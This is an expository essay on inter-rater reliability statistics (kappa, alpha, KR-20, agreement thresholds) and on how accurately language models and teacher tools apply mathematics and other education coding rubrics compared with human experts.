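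Hayes and Krippendorff would abandon kappa because systematic disagreement between coders can raise their score. Artstein and Poesio also prefer pooled frequencies for measuring reliability, but say the choice usually makes little difference, and even less with more coders. They still see a use for kappa, because if an optimist and a pessimist both recommend a stock, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two optimists.

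### Where the thresholds come from

Coleman lists 70 percent as the usual minimum for exact agreement. A 2004 handbook chapter cited by Wilhelm and colleagues suggests 80 to 90 percent, or 70 percent for complex instruments. To find out where the habit of accepting 0.7 or 0.8 began, Wilhelm and colleagues asked methodologists and searched the literature and statistics textbooks, but they found no agreed history. They suspect that researchers mistakenly borrowed the figures from test theory, which uses them to judge whether answers to the questions on one test are consistent with each other.

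The best-known labels for kappa come from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), a statistical methods paper by J. R. Landis and G. G. Koch that used a clinical diagnosis example. Landis and Koch call values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Joseph Fleiss, another statistician, called values below 0.40 poor and those above 0.75 excellent. The textbook coders' kappa of 0.39 is therefore fair on Landis and Koch's scale and poor on Fleiss's.

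In his 1980 textbook on content analysis, Krippendorff discounted agreement values below about 0.67, allowed tentative conclusions from values between there and 0.80, and accepted firm conclusions from values above 0.80. According to Di Eugenio and Glass, he considered this only a plausible standard that had emerged from work with colleagues. Computational linguists adopted it anyway after an influential 1996 article by Jean Carletta. Krippendorff later became stricter and, as Artstein and Poesio report, called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

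If these numbers are treated as strict limits, the same codes can pass or fail depending on how kappa is calculated. Di Eugenio and Glass describe a set of 150 codes for which kappa is 0.672 when the coders' frequencies are kept separate and 0.663 when they are pooled, so only the first value passes the 0.67 cutoff.

### How much agreement is enough?

Whether the coders' disagreements matter depends on how the data are used. In the 200-task example, each coder put 30 tasks at the two high levels, so their disagreements cancel out and both would report that 15 percent of the textbook's tasks are demanding. But if a teacher asked for a list of the demanding tasks, each coder's list would include 12 that the other had rated as low-level.

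Wilhelm and colleagues tested how much rater disagreement matters when researchers relate classroom scores to student achievement, a common use of such scores. They invented an observation instrument with ten rubrics scored from 0 to 4 and simulated ratings of 100 classrooms. To create a second rater, they changed between 10 and 40 percent of the scores by either one or two points, up or down at random. They averaged the scores across raters and rubrics, then correlated the result with simulated achievement, which correlated at about 0.40 with the first rater's scores. They ran the simulation 100 times.

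| Exact agreement | Correlation, scores off by one | Correlation, scores off by two |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 70% | 0.385 | 0.340 |
| 80% | 0.392 | 0.358 |
| 90% | 0.398 | 0.383 |

Raters who agreed 60 percent of the time but never missed by more than a point did about as well as raters who agreed 90 percent of the time and missed by two points. A strict 80 percent agreement rule would reject the 60 percent raters with small misses (0.381) and accept the 80 percent raters with large ones (0.358). Ordinary kappa would not have distinguished small misses from large ones, because at 60 percent agreement it was 0.46 for small misses and 0.47 for large ones. The rank correlation between raters did differ, at 0.83 for small misses and 0.31 for large ones.

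Wilhelm and colleagues therefore recommend reporting exact values instead of "above 0.80", and pairing a measure of agreement such as kappa with a correlation. In *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, Stemler (2004) had likewise argued that describing inter-rater reliability as a single concept is at best imprecise.

The correlations in the simulation remained strong partly because each classroom's score was an average of twenty ratings, and random errors tend to cancel in an average. A single TAG code for a single task is not averaged, so its random error is not reduced in this way. None of these coefficients can detect a systematic error that both coders share.

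### Passing by luck

A coefficient calculated from a sample is only an estimate of what the coders would have achieved on all the tasks, and small samples make poor estimates. A rough formula for the standard error of kappa is

$$SE(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-A_e}\sqrt{\frac{A_o(1-A_o)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of double-coded tasks. Take 36 tasks, the number that Stein and colleagues double coded, and 79 percent agreement on a single decision. If the levels are equally common, the 95 percent interval for kappa runs from about 0.54 to 0.90. With the skewed textbook it runs from about zero to 0.78, which is too wide to be of much use. The formula is unreliable for samples this small and skewed, but more precise methods wouldn't rescue the estimate.

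Hayes and Krippendorff instead draw thousands of new samples from the observed pairs of codes and recalculate alpha for each one. In their example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-level scale of how competitive a political challenger seemed. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a 95 percent probability that the true value was below 0.80, but only about a 1 percent probability that it was below 0.70. These probabilities are more useful than a test of whether agreement exceeds chance, which Cohen considered trivial.

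Education researchers often check agreement between coders on a small sample, and if it passes a threshold, the coders code the rest of the data separately. In *Can We Rely on IRR?*, Eagan, Rogers and colleagues (2017) found that over 97 percent of the articles they reviewed on computer-supported collaborative learning appeared to follow this routine. They then simulated pairs of coders deciding whether a code applied to each of 10,000 items, with true kappas from 0.30 to 1. They drew a random sample from each pair's data and checked whether its kappa exceeded 0.65. The table gives the error rates, the share of passing samples whose full data would have failed.

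| How often the code applies | 40 items | 80 items | 200 items | 400 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 28% | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| 10% | 26% | 18% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 50% | 14% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

If a code applies to a tenth of the items, about one in four passes on a 40-item sample is undeserved. Eagan, Brohinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Reliability of Inter-Rater Reliability*, found similar problems with four other statistics, so switching from kappa to one of those would not solve the problem.

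He, Baker and colleagues, in *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, object that this method counts a true kappa just below the threshold as no better than one of 0.30. They fixed the true kappa and calculated how often a sample would pass. With a threshold of 0.70 and 40 items, coders pass 30 percent of the time if their true kappa is 0.65, 18 percent if it is 0.60, and 5 percent if it is 0.50. With 200 items, coders at 0.60 pass 3 percent of the time. The paper also suggests setting the threshold above the kappa you need. If you need 0.65 and require 0.75 on a sample of 200, coders whose true kappa is 0.65 will pass 2.4 percent of the time.

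The objection is reasonable, since nobody has shown that 0.69 is unacceptable and 0.71 is fine. The 2017 error rates also depend on how many bad pairs of coders the simulation includes. But in He and colleagues' simulation, the code applies to about half the items, which is close to the best case. Doing-mathematics tasks are much rarer in a typical textbook, and the 2017 table shows that small samples are least trustworthy for rare codes. Both simulations used yes-or-no codes, so neither gives exact sample sizes for four ordered levels.

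Eagan and colleagues recommend a statistic called Shaffer's rho, named after their co-author David Williamson Shaffer. To calculate it, researchers simulate many datasets that resemble the real one but have agreement below the threshold, then draw a sample from each the same way they drew the real sample. Rho is the share of simulated samples that show higher agreement than the real one. A low rho means that coders whose agreement is below the threshold would rarely have scored so well.

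Repeated attempts also make passing more likely. After a failed sample, researchers usually hold a discussion and then test a new sample. The discussion may improve agreement, but even if it changes nothing, coders with a true kappa of 0.60 have an 18 percent chance of passing each 40-item sample at the 0.70 threshold, and a 45 percent chance of passing at least one of three. Readers can't tell how many attempts it took to pass unless the researchers report the failures.

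## How accurately do language models apply the four-level rubric?

In the most direct test, by Fox and colleagues, eleven AI tools chose the same TAG level as trained experts about 62 percent of the time. The researchers attached the TAG, asked whether each of twelve tasks was high or low in cognitive demand, and requested detailed reasoning and a table. They did not refine the prompt, because they wanted to see what a teacher would get from a simple request.

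Six of the tools were general-purpose chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-5, the free version of Claude, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Perplexity Pro. The other five were products for teachers: Brisk, Coteach, Khanmigo, Magic School and School.AI. These run on other companies' models (Coteach uses Claude, for example) and averaged 63 percent, about the same as the chatbots' 61 percent. The test took place on October 30, 2025, according to a follow-up, *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026), so the results describe models that are now more than a year old.

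DeepSeek did best, matching the experts on ten of the twelve tasks (83 percent), and Coteach matched them on nine. ChatGPT, Claude and Khanmigo tied for last with six each (50 percent). The table adds up the codes from all eleven tools.

| Expert label | Tools: memorization | Tools: procedures without connections | Tools: procedures with connections | Tools: doing mathematics | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
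| Memorization | 15 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| Procedures without connections | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Procedures with connections | 0 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 76% |
| Doing mathematics | 0 | 0 | 24 | 9 | 27% |

(The paper's own summary differs slightly. It gives 44 and 75 percent for the first and third rows, and it reports 133 classifications instead of 132 because it counts 15 doing-mathematics codes where its full table has 14.)

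### High or low

Only six of the 132 codes are on the wrong side of the line between low and high demand. Kappa pooled over all the tools is 0.49 for the four levels and 0.91 for low versus high. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.76, because most of the wrong codes are off by one level.

Fox and colleagues also asked only whether each task was high or low demand. They took the four-level codes from the category that each tool named in its analysis. ChatGPT classified all six low-demand tasks as procedures without connections and all six high-demand tasks as procedures with connections. It therefore got every high-or-low answer right but tied for last place on the four-level codes. DeepSeek and Coteach, which led on the four-level codes, each got one high-or-low answer wrong. A prompt that asked for one of the four levels might have produced a different ranking, and perhaps a higher average.

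Three of the six serious errors were on one task, the light-bulb problem that tells students to set up a proportion. The experts rated it procedures with connections. Claude, DeepSeek and Khanmigo rated it low-level, while Brisk and Perplexity rated it doing mathematics. The low rating has some support in the TAG, which counts a task as algorithmic if it specifically calls for a procedure. The other three errors are harder to defend. Gemini rated the 10 by 10 grid task low-level, and Claude and Coteach rated the true-or-false question about 4/100 and 4/96 high-level.

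### The pull toward the middle

In 40 of the 50 mismatches, the tools moved a task from an outer level to the middle level next to it. They moved a task the other way only four times, from procedures with connections to doing mathematics. Random confusion between neighbouring levels should have produced both kinds of mistake about equally often.

The perfect score on procedures without connections is less impressive because the tools used that label 53 times and were wrong 20 times. They used the memorization label only 15 times and were right every time.

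Fox and colleagues suggest several causes but did not test them. Procedural tasks may be common in the models' training data, or the tools may default to the middle levels when uncertain, as people do on rating scales. The second explanation fits poorly because the TAG lists its levels under two headings, low and high, and a tool that defaulted to the middle would often have placed tasks under the wrong one.

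The wording of the TAG could explain much of the pattern. Under the TAG, memorization tasks cannot be solved with a procedure, either because none exists or because there isn't enough time to use one. A procedure for converting 1/2 to a decimal does exist, and seven tools classified that task as procedures without connections. The experts' label, memorization, depends on knowing that most students no longer need the procedure. At the other end of the scale, the TAG defines doing mathematics largely by the absence of a well-rehearsed path, while procedures with connections has visible signs such as diagrams. The rectangle task comes with a diagram, and eight tools classified it as procedures with connections.

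At least one mismatch is probably due partly to file conversion. Fox and colleagues reprint ChatGPT's answer on the task about 1/2 and 1/4, in which it noted that the two fraction symbols were missing from the uploaded file but decided that this made no difference. "Procedures without connections" is a sensible guess when the fractions are unknown. But ChatGPT still misjudged cognitive demand by treating the fractions as irrelevant, since they are almost all that distinguishes this task from the one about 3/8.

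### The reasons the tools gave

Fox and colleagues also had experts match each statement in the explanations behind the six high-or-low errors to the characteristics that the TAG lists for the correct level. A characteristic scored 0 if the tool never mentioned it, 1 if the reasoning about it was wrong, 2 if it was partly right and 3 if it was fully right. Most scores fell between 1 and 2, so the tools usually addressed the relevant features but reasoned badly about them. Fox and colleagues conclude that the tools gave too much weight to surface features, such as the word "procedure".

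Coteach wrote that the comparison of 4/100 with 4/96 could not be solved by memorization or a routine algorithm, and that it was not a commonly memorized fact. The experts gave this reasoning a 2 because they agreed with the last point but not with the claim about algorithms. Their two judgments together describe a procedure without connections, but neither Coteach nor the experts assigned the task to that level.

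The sample is small, with only six explanations, all for wrong answers. The paper's discussion says that explanations of correct answers also often scored between 1 and 2, but the method it describes covers only the errors. Without scores for both, readers cannot tell whether poor reasoning caused the mistakes or was equally common when the tools were right.

### The disputed T-shirt task

The tools did worst on the T-shirt task with the $15 set-up fee, which Fox and colleagues call Task K. Only DeepSeek classified it as "doing mathematics", as the experts had. The other ten tools chose "procedures with connections", and they tended to explain that the solution path was predictable and the task left nothing open-ended to explore.

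Fox and colleagues defend the expert label on the grounds that the task has a real-world setting and requires students to build and explain their own equation. But the same is true of Task I, the version with a table of prices. It ends with the same question, and the experts rated it as procedures with connections.

The table does suggest a method. Each extra shirt adds $8, so the equation must contain 8 times the number of shirts. Students who have only the story must decide what varies and how the amounts combine. But the story states both numbers, while students using the table must find the $15 by subtracting 8 from 23. Grok classified the table version as doing mathematics and ranked it above the story version, the reverse of the experts' order.

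The answer also depends on the student. For someone who has just spent a week on taxi fares and phone plans, the solution path is well rehearsed, so the task would probably count as a procedure under O'Sullivan and colleagues' rule. Both the expert label and the tools' answer are therefore defensible. Fox and colleagues did not measure how often trained experts agree with one another on these tasks, and they recommend that future studies do so.

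Changing this one label to procedures with connections would raise the tools' average accuracy from 62 to 69 percent. It would not remove their tendency to choose the middle levels, because they classified the other two doing-mathematics tasks correctly in only 8 of 22 attempts.

### What twelve tasks can show

A tool that gets seven of twelve tasks right has a measured accuracy of 58 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 32 to 81 percent. Even the gap between DeepSeek, the most accurate tool, and ChatGPT, the least accurate, could be due to chance. Only one of the two was right on eight tasks, and DeepSeek was right on six of those. If each were equally likely to be the one that was right, a split at least that uneven would occur 29 percent of the time.

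Pooling the tools' ratings adds little evidence, because all the tools rated the same twelve tasks and some share a base model. School.AI, which runs on ChatGPT's models, gave the same code as ChatGPT on eleven of the twelve. Each tool rated each task only once, so the results do not show how much its codes would vary between attempts.

Teacher trainers use these tasks because they challenge people's thinking about cognitive demand, and ordinary exercises may be easier to classify. The textbook of routine exercises from the previous section has 5, 80, 10 and 5 percent of its tasks at the four levels. If the tools made mistakes at the same rate within each level as they did here, their accuracy on that book would rise to 91 percent and kappa to 0.72, because they made no mistakes at the book's most common level. They would still miss almost three quarters of the doing-mathematics tasks, which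 are the ones a teacher would most want help finding. The projection assumes that three short examples, one of which names the procedure to use, represent every routine exercise.

### Raising a task's demand

Teachers may also want a tool to improve a weak task. In *Can AI Tools Transform Low-Demand Math Tasks?*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) asked the same eleven tools to rewrite each of the set's six low-demand tasks as a procedure with connections. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1. The paper reports a success rate of 64 percent, but its appendix lists 38 successes in 61 completed attempts, which is 62 percent. Of the remaining rewrites, 14 stayed at a low level and nine went past the target level to "doing mathematics".

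In the task about 1/2 and 1/4, Magic School changed the fractions to 3/4 and 2/5, told students to use long division, and added requests for a picture and explanations. The experts considered the additions superficial. Coteach made the true-or-false comparison too demanding, turning it into a seven-part project about school gardens in which students had to find a general rule and invent their own problem.

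Tools that classified tasks well were not noticeably better at rewriting them. The correlation was −0.35, but with eleven tools the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.79 to 0.32. ChatGPT had never labelled a task as "doing mathematics", yet the experts put three of its six rewrites at that level, so it could evidently produce such tasks.

The experts' judgements deserve some caution too. Three experts each rated a third of the rewrites, then discussed all of them, and the most experienced settled any disputes. Their protocol counts a rewrite as a failure if it changes the task's numbers, but one of the paper's examples of success is a ChatGPT rewrite that replaces 4/96 = x/6000 with a question about a map on which 2 inches represent 50 miles.

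### Tests with other codebooks

Researchers have run similar tests with other education codebooks, and the results vary as widely as they do for human coders. Smith, Koressel and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist with Education Research?*, had three models match 100 state computer science standards to a list of national ones and say whether each pair was identical, similar or more loosely related. The models disagreed with the human expert about the matching standard in 41 to 52 cases. Smith and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but that understates the models' performance because they were choosing from a long list. Claude found a match for 26 standards that the expert had considered unlike any national standard, and only once found no match where the expert had found one. ChatGPT never used the "based on" category, much as it later avoided the outer levels of the TAG.

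Language models are fairly accurate at applying Bloom's taxonomy, which has six levels. *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy* (Kumar, Gulwani and Singh, 2025) reports that the best models, from OpenAI and Google, classified 72 to 73 percent of 600 sentences correctly. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores for GPT-5 on 4,179 questions from five collections. The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed items and false alarms. GPT-5 scored 0.71 to 0.76 without examples, and 0.76 to 0.84 when experts supplied examples and lists of typical verbs for each level.

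The improvement may partly reflect how people labelled the questions. If the original coders relied on verbs, despite warnings like Webb's, a model with the same list of verbs will agree with them more often. The models also classified every question in each collection. If that included the examples in the prompt, the prompt gave the answers to up to 60 of the 126 questions in the smallest collection.

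Faraji and colleagues also trained older classifiers on one collection at a time. One, based on the language model BERT, scored 0.76 to 0.91 on new questions from the same collection, but its score fell by an average of 0.28 on the others. Some of that drop probably occurred because coders interpreted the levels differently in each collection. Even a model that applies the taxonomy well cannot match a collection's coders perfectly without information about their conventions.

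Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, compared models with human experts at judging how much of a passage a reader needs to check a statement: one sentence, several, or more than the passage provides. GPT-4o had the best F1 score of the models, 0.75, against 0.87 for the experts. It scored 0.84 when it only had to judge whether the statements were true, so solving an item did not guarantee that it could identify how much of the passage the item required. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because the answer key was based on their own codes.

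The choice of material can also make a model look accurate. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models score twelve science units from 0 to 3, and two experts then marked whether they agreed with the scores. The experts accepted 87 percent of Gemini's scores and 37 percent of Claude's. All the units came from programs already known for their quality, and Gemini's average score was 2.96, so a model that gave everything a 3 would probably have done about as well.

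There are fewer tests of newer models. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), three models sorted 750 reading questions into three cognitive categories. An expert resolved 83 flagged questions, then checked 18 of the questions on which all three models agreed and found no errors. That is encouraging, but a sample of 18 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 15 percent on such questions.

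*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on a harder judgement. The models read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions and diagnosed why the student went wrong, for example because of a conceptual gap or a slip in a procedure. Their kappas with the final human labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.60. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.59 with each other before they settled their disagreements. These results do not quite show that the models match a human rater, because either rater would probably have scored higher against final labels that both had helped to set. Gemini 3.6 Flash, set to its maximum reasoning effort, did no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

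| Study | Models | Match with human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, computer science standards | ChatGPT, Claude and Llama as of July 2024 | 59%, 48% and 54% |
| Hwang and colleagues, reading statements | GPT-4o (best of eight models) | F1 0.75 |
| He and colleagues, science units | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84%, 37% and 87% |
| Faraji and colleagues, Bloom's taxonomy | GPT-5 | F1 0.71 to 0.84 |
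| *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, reading questions | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 | 18 of 18 unanimous codes checked |
| Cohn and colleagues, tutoring sessions | GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | Kappa 0.52, 0.60 and 0.56 |

None of these studies used the TAG. The newest general-purpose model that Fox and colleagues have tested with it is Gemini 3 Flash. In December 2025, it matched the experts on seven of the twelve tasks, the same number as its predecessor. The tutoring results suggest that a newer model would not necessarily do better, but diagnosing a student's spoken mistake is so different from rating a printed task that a newer model would have to be tested on the TAG itself.

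## Why does it matter that a model's errors are systematic?

Two model judges can have the same accuracy and the same kappa and still mislead people in different ways. Suppose experts have sorted 100 tasks, 25 at each TAG level, and two judges code them. Judge P gets 19 tasks right at every level and spreads the other six evenly over the wrong levels. Judge Q gets every task at the two middle levels right, but moves 12 of the 25 memorization tasks up one level and 12 of the 25 doing-mathematics tasks down one. (This is a milder version of the pull toward the middle that Fox and colleagues found in real tools.)

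| Expert label | P: 1 | P: 2 | P: 3 | P: 4 | Q: 1 | Q: 2 | Q: 3 | Q: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memorization | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Procedures without connections | 2 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Procedures with connections | 2 | 2 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 4. Doing mathematics | 2 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 13 | 37 | 37 | 13 |

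Judges P and Q each agree with the experts on 76 tasks, so both have a kappa of 0.68. Their quadratic weighted kappas differ. Q's is 0.88 because it never misses by more than one level, while P's is still 0.68 because it sometimes confuses memorization with doing mathematics. A researcher who followed the usual advice to use weighted kappa for ordered levels would choose Q.

### Which judge is better?

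Q is a bad choice for anyone who wants to know how much doing mathematics a textbook contains, because its estimate would be 13 percent when the true share is 25. Coding more tasks doesn't correct this error. If Q coded 100 tasks from a large collection with equally many tasks at each level, the 95 percent interval for the share would run from about 6 to 20 percent. With 10,000 tasks it would run from 12.3 to 13.7 percent, which is narrower but still excludes the true share. P's estimate would settle at 25 percent.

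Q makes no errors that matter to a teacher who only wants to avoid low-level tasks, because it never confuses low with high demand. P confuses them on 16 of the 100 tasks.

P's accurate totals also depend on the levels being equally common. Suppose both judges grade the textbook of routine exercises from earlier, and each judge's error rate within each level is the same as before.

| Level | True share | P reports | Q reports |
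|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 5% | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| Procedures without connections | 80% | 62.4% | 82.4% |
| Procedures with connections | 10% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
| Doing mathematics | 5% | 11.4% | 2.6% |

P's reported share of doing mathematics is now more than twice the true share. For every 100 tasks in the book, 1.2 of the five that are truly doing mathematics are placed at other levels, while 7.6 from other levels are counted as doing mathematics, because there are so many more of those tasks to misclassify. Errors that are random for each task cancel in the totals only if about as many tasks enter a level as leave it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that both random and systematic errors can bias a later analysis, even when agreement is high.

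Q correctly puts the share of high-demand tasks in this book at 15 percent, while P puts it at 26 percent. Two thirds of the tasks that P labels "doing mathematics" belong in other categories. Q uses that label only where it is correct, but misses almost half of the tasks that should have it.

P's errors are easier to remove if they are random. Suppose P has an independent 24 percent chance of error each time it codes a task. If it codes every task five times and a researcher keeps the most common answer, accuracy rises from 76 to about 95 percent, and the reported share of "doing mathematics" tasks in the routine textbook falls from 11.4 to 6.3 percent. If Q misplaces the same tasks every time, five runs give the same result as one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also makes this point about models that compare two answers, where a preference for whichever answer comes first can skew the majority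 verdict even when trials are repeated.

The table from a single run can't show whether P's errors are random in this sense. P might misplace the same 24 tasks every time for reasons unrelated to their level, such as an odd response to certain words. Checking this requires running P again on the same tasks.

### Separating the two kinds of disagreement

Most agreement coefficients combine systematic and random disagreement in one number. In *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008), Krippendorff proposed measuring each separately and reporting the results alongside alpha. He had suggested such measures for numerical scores in 1970, and the 2008 article extended them to categories with no numerical scale. He wanted them to help researchers write better coding instructions and to warn them which kind of error they face. A coder who always puts one kind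 of task in a different category than other coders do has probably read a rule differently, and a clearer rule may fix that. Scattered errors give much less indication of which instructions to change.

A simpler calculation than Krippendorff's shows how many of a judge's disagreements with the experts shift the totals. It adds up the differences between the judge's total and the experts' total at each level, ignoring the signs, and halves the sum because each misplaced task counts twice, once in the level it left and once in the level it joined. Q's totals are each off by 12, which gives 24 after halving, so all 24 of its disagreements shift the totals. P also has 24 disagreements, but its totals match the experts' exactly, so the calculation gives zero.

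The extension to categories matters here because a numerical measure of bias can completely miss Q's pattern of errors. If the levels are scored 1 to 4, the experts and Q both average 2.5, because the 12 tasks Q rates higher than the experts do balance the 12 it rates lower.

Something similar may happen in essay scoring, where researchers often report the average signed error. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared several open models with human scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.20. The model was plainly harsh, and five essays were enough to detect it. When the same model scored the content of essays from another collection, its average error was only 0.02, but weighted kappa was still 0.41. Its content scores had a standard deviation of 0.71, compared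 with 0.99 for the human scores, so some of the disagreement could come from bunching toward the middle.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a real judge with nearly the same kappa as P and Q. A language model and a person sorted 521 fields from bibliography entries into three categories. They agreed on 80.4 percent, for a kappa of 0.67. The model used one category 158 times and the person used it 112 times. For another category, the counts were 265 and 312. By the calculation above, 47 of their 102 disagreements appear as a shift in the totals. Many of the disagreements were in two fields, the type of publication and its digital identifier, where the model treated mismatches in a consistent way that the person didn't share. Without those two fields, kappa was 0.84.

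It helps to look at where the disagreements are before deciding that a judge is simply unreliable. Meyer, Mieskes and colleagues (2014), in *DKPro Agreement*, offer software that calculates agreement for each category and each coder, and they call systematic disagreement "often overlooked". They demonstrate the software on a small example from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, in which three people code nine items. Alpha is 0.64 overall but only 0.38 for category 1, because the coders disagree on three items and only the first coder chose category 1 on all three.

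### When a program learns from the codes

Jean Carletta's 1996 article popularized Krippendorff's cutoffs among computational linguists, but she later helped to show that meeting them guarantees little. Krippendorff argued for 0.8 on the grounds that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when agreement is below that level, and he assumed that coders' disagreements were random. Computational linguists, however, mostly use codes as examples to train programs to assign codes themselves.

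In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated this use. They created 3,000 items, each with a true label (one of five) and a feature that partly predicted it. Then they corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items with the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. Testing against the true labels is possible only in a simulation, because nobody has them in a real project.

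They varied how strongly the feature predicted the label, in eight steps, and how often the coder erred, in 200 steps that covered kappas from 0 to 1. They also varied whether the coder made random mistakes or overused the least common label.

When the coder's mistakes were random, the network performed better than it appeared to. It learned the real relationship and ignored the noise, but was marked wrong whenever it was right and the coder was wrong. When the coder overused a label, the network learned that bias along with the real relationship. It was then marked right for repeating the coder's errors, so at lower kappas it appeared to perform better than it did. This inflation began below a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature was a very strong predictor. With moderate or strong predictors it occurred at kappas that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could occur even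 above 0.8. Replacing kappa with alpha, or changing the amount of data, made little difference.

P and Q show the same effect in an extreme form. A program that learned everything learnable from P's codes would be correct on every task but match P on only 76 percent of them. A program that learned everything from Q's codes, including which tasks Q misplaces, would match Q on every task but be correct on only 76 percent. A researcher would face the same gap between agreement and accuracy after having a large model code thousands of tasks, training a cheaper model on the results and testing it on more of the large model's codes.

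Reidsma and Carletta suggest keeping only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. Q fails this test because whenever it disagrees with an expert who chose level 1, it chooses level 2. On a common measure of association from 0 to 1, Q's disagreements score 1 and P's score 0.33. P's score is above zero because a set of disagreements contains no matches, which by itself creates a slight association that a careful test has to allow for. Reidsma and Carletta add that the check can miss some patterns, for instance when few items have two codes.

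### Statistics that need no expert labels

All of these comparisons need a second set of codes, and most need codes that someone trusts. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, ranks accuracy against a trusted standard as stronger evidence than agreement between coders. But he notes that such standards are rarely available, and that a researcher who had one would have little reason to code the data, so he recommends agreement as the usual measure.

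This advice is reasonable for people who err independently, but following it would mean rejecting P and accepting Q. Two judges like P, making errors independently, would agree on about 60 percent of the tasks (a kappa of 0.46), while two judges with Q's exact habit would agree on all 100.

Other statistics avoid even the second coder. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which dates from 1937 and applies to tests with right-or-wrong questions. Researchers can also calculate it when a judge checks answers against a list of yes-or-no elements, as many rubrics for grading reasoning require:

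$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of elements, $p_j$ is the share of answers that satisfy element $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If the elements are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum in the numerator and KR-20 is zero. If answers that satisfy one element tend to satisfy the others too, the totals vary more and KR-20 moves toward 1. KR-20 therefore measures how consistently the elements rank the answers.

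Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether it also measures the judge. Zhu wrote ten-element checklists for 15 science questions and built 210 short answers, each containing a random selection of the elements. Zhu often replaced a missing element with a sentence on a similar point. Because Zhu built the answers, the correct verdict on every element was known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then checked the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them.

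KR-20 was 0.5223 on the model's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. Because a perfect judge would have scored about the same, a KR-20 of 0.52 doesn't show that the model judged poorly.

Nearly all of the model's mistakes raised scores. It accepted 10.4 percent of the elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve, which the answer never mentions. On average, its totals were almost half an element too high. Answers that should have failed would therefore tend to pass, whatever the pass mark, and KR-20 does not detect this.

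The two coefficients match almost perfectly partly by luck. If the model had made independent errors at the same rates, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47. But its errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which spread out the totals and brought the coefficient back up. This made the model look more reliable than independent errors would have.

Variation in answer quality affects KR-20 even more. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with the same error rate produced a KR-20 of 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality and 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

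KR-20 divides the variation in the verdicts among the answers, the elements and a remainder. It can't isolate the judge's effect because the same model, with the same prompt, gave all 1,800 verdicts. Measuring that effect would require verdicts from a different model or prompt. If the judge is generous toward a particular answer, that answer looks better, and if it is generous about a particular element, that element looks easier. The verdicts alone can't show whether either has happened.

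Zhu found that two other statistics of this kind are also below 1 even when every verdict is correct. One ranges from 0.54 to 0.68, depending on the pass mark, and the other from 0.75 to 0.85.

Rerunning the same prompt isn't enough to validate a model's scores. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the model gave identical scores both times, which yields a perfect coefficient of 1 whether or not the scores are right. Zhu recommends obtaining expert labels or varying the wording of the instruction. Varying the wording produces some variance to estimate, but it can't reveal a bias that persists across every wording. Only expert labels can show how often the model wrongly accepts or rejects an element.

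The experiment used one model and artificial answers, and 30 answers dropped out because the model's output was unusable, so its error rates probably don't apply to other judges. The argument about variance doesn't depend on those rates.

### Human raters are biased too

Human raters also make systematic errors, which researchers have studied for about a century. Some raters are more severe than others. Some let an overall impression influence their scores for separate qualities (halo), and some avoid the ends of the scale (central tendency). It seems unfair to reject a model for such errors if they don't disqualify people.

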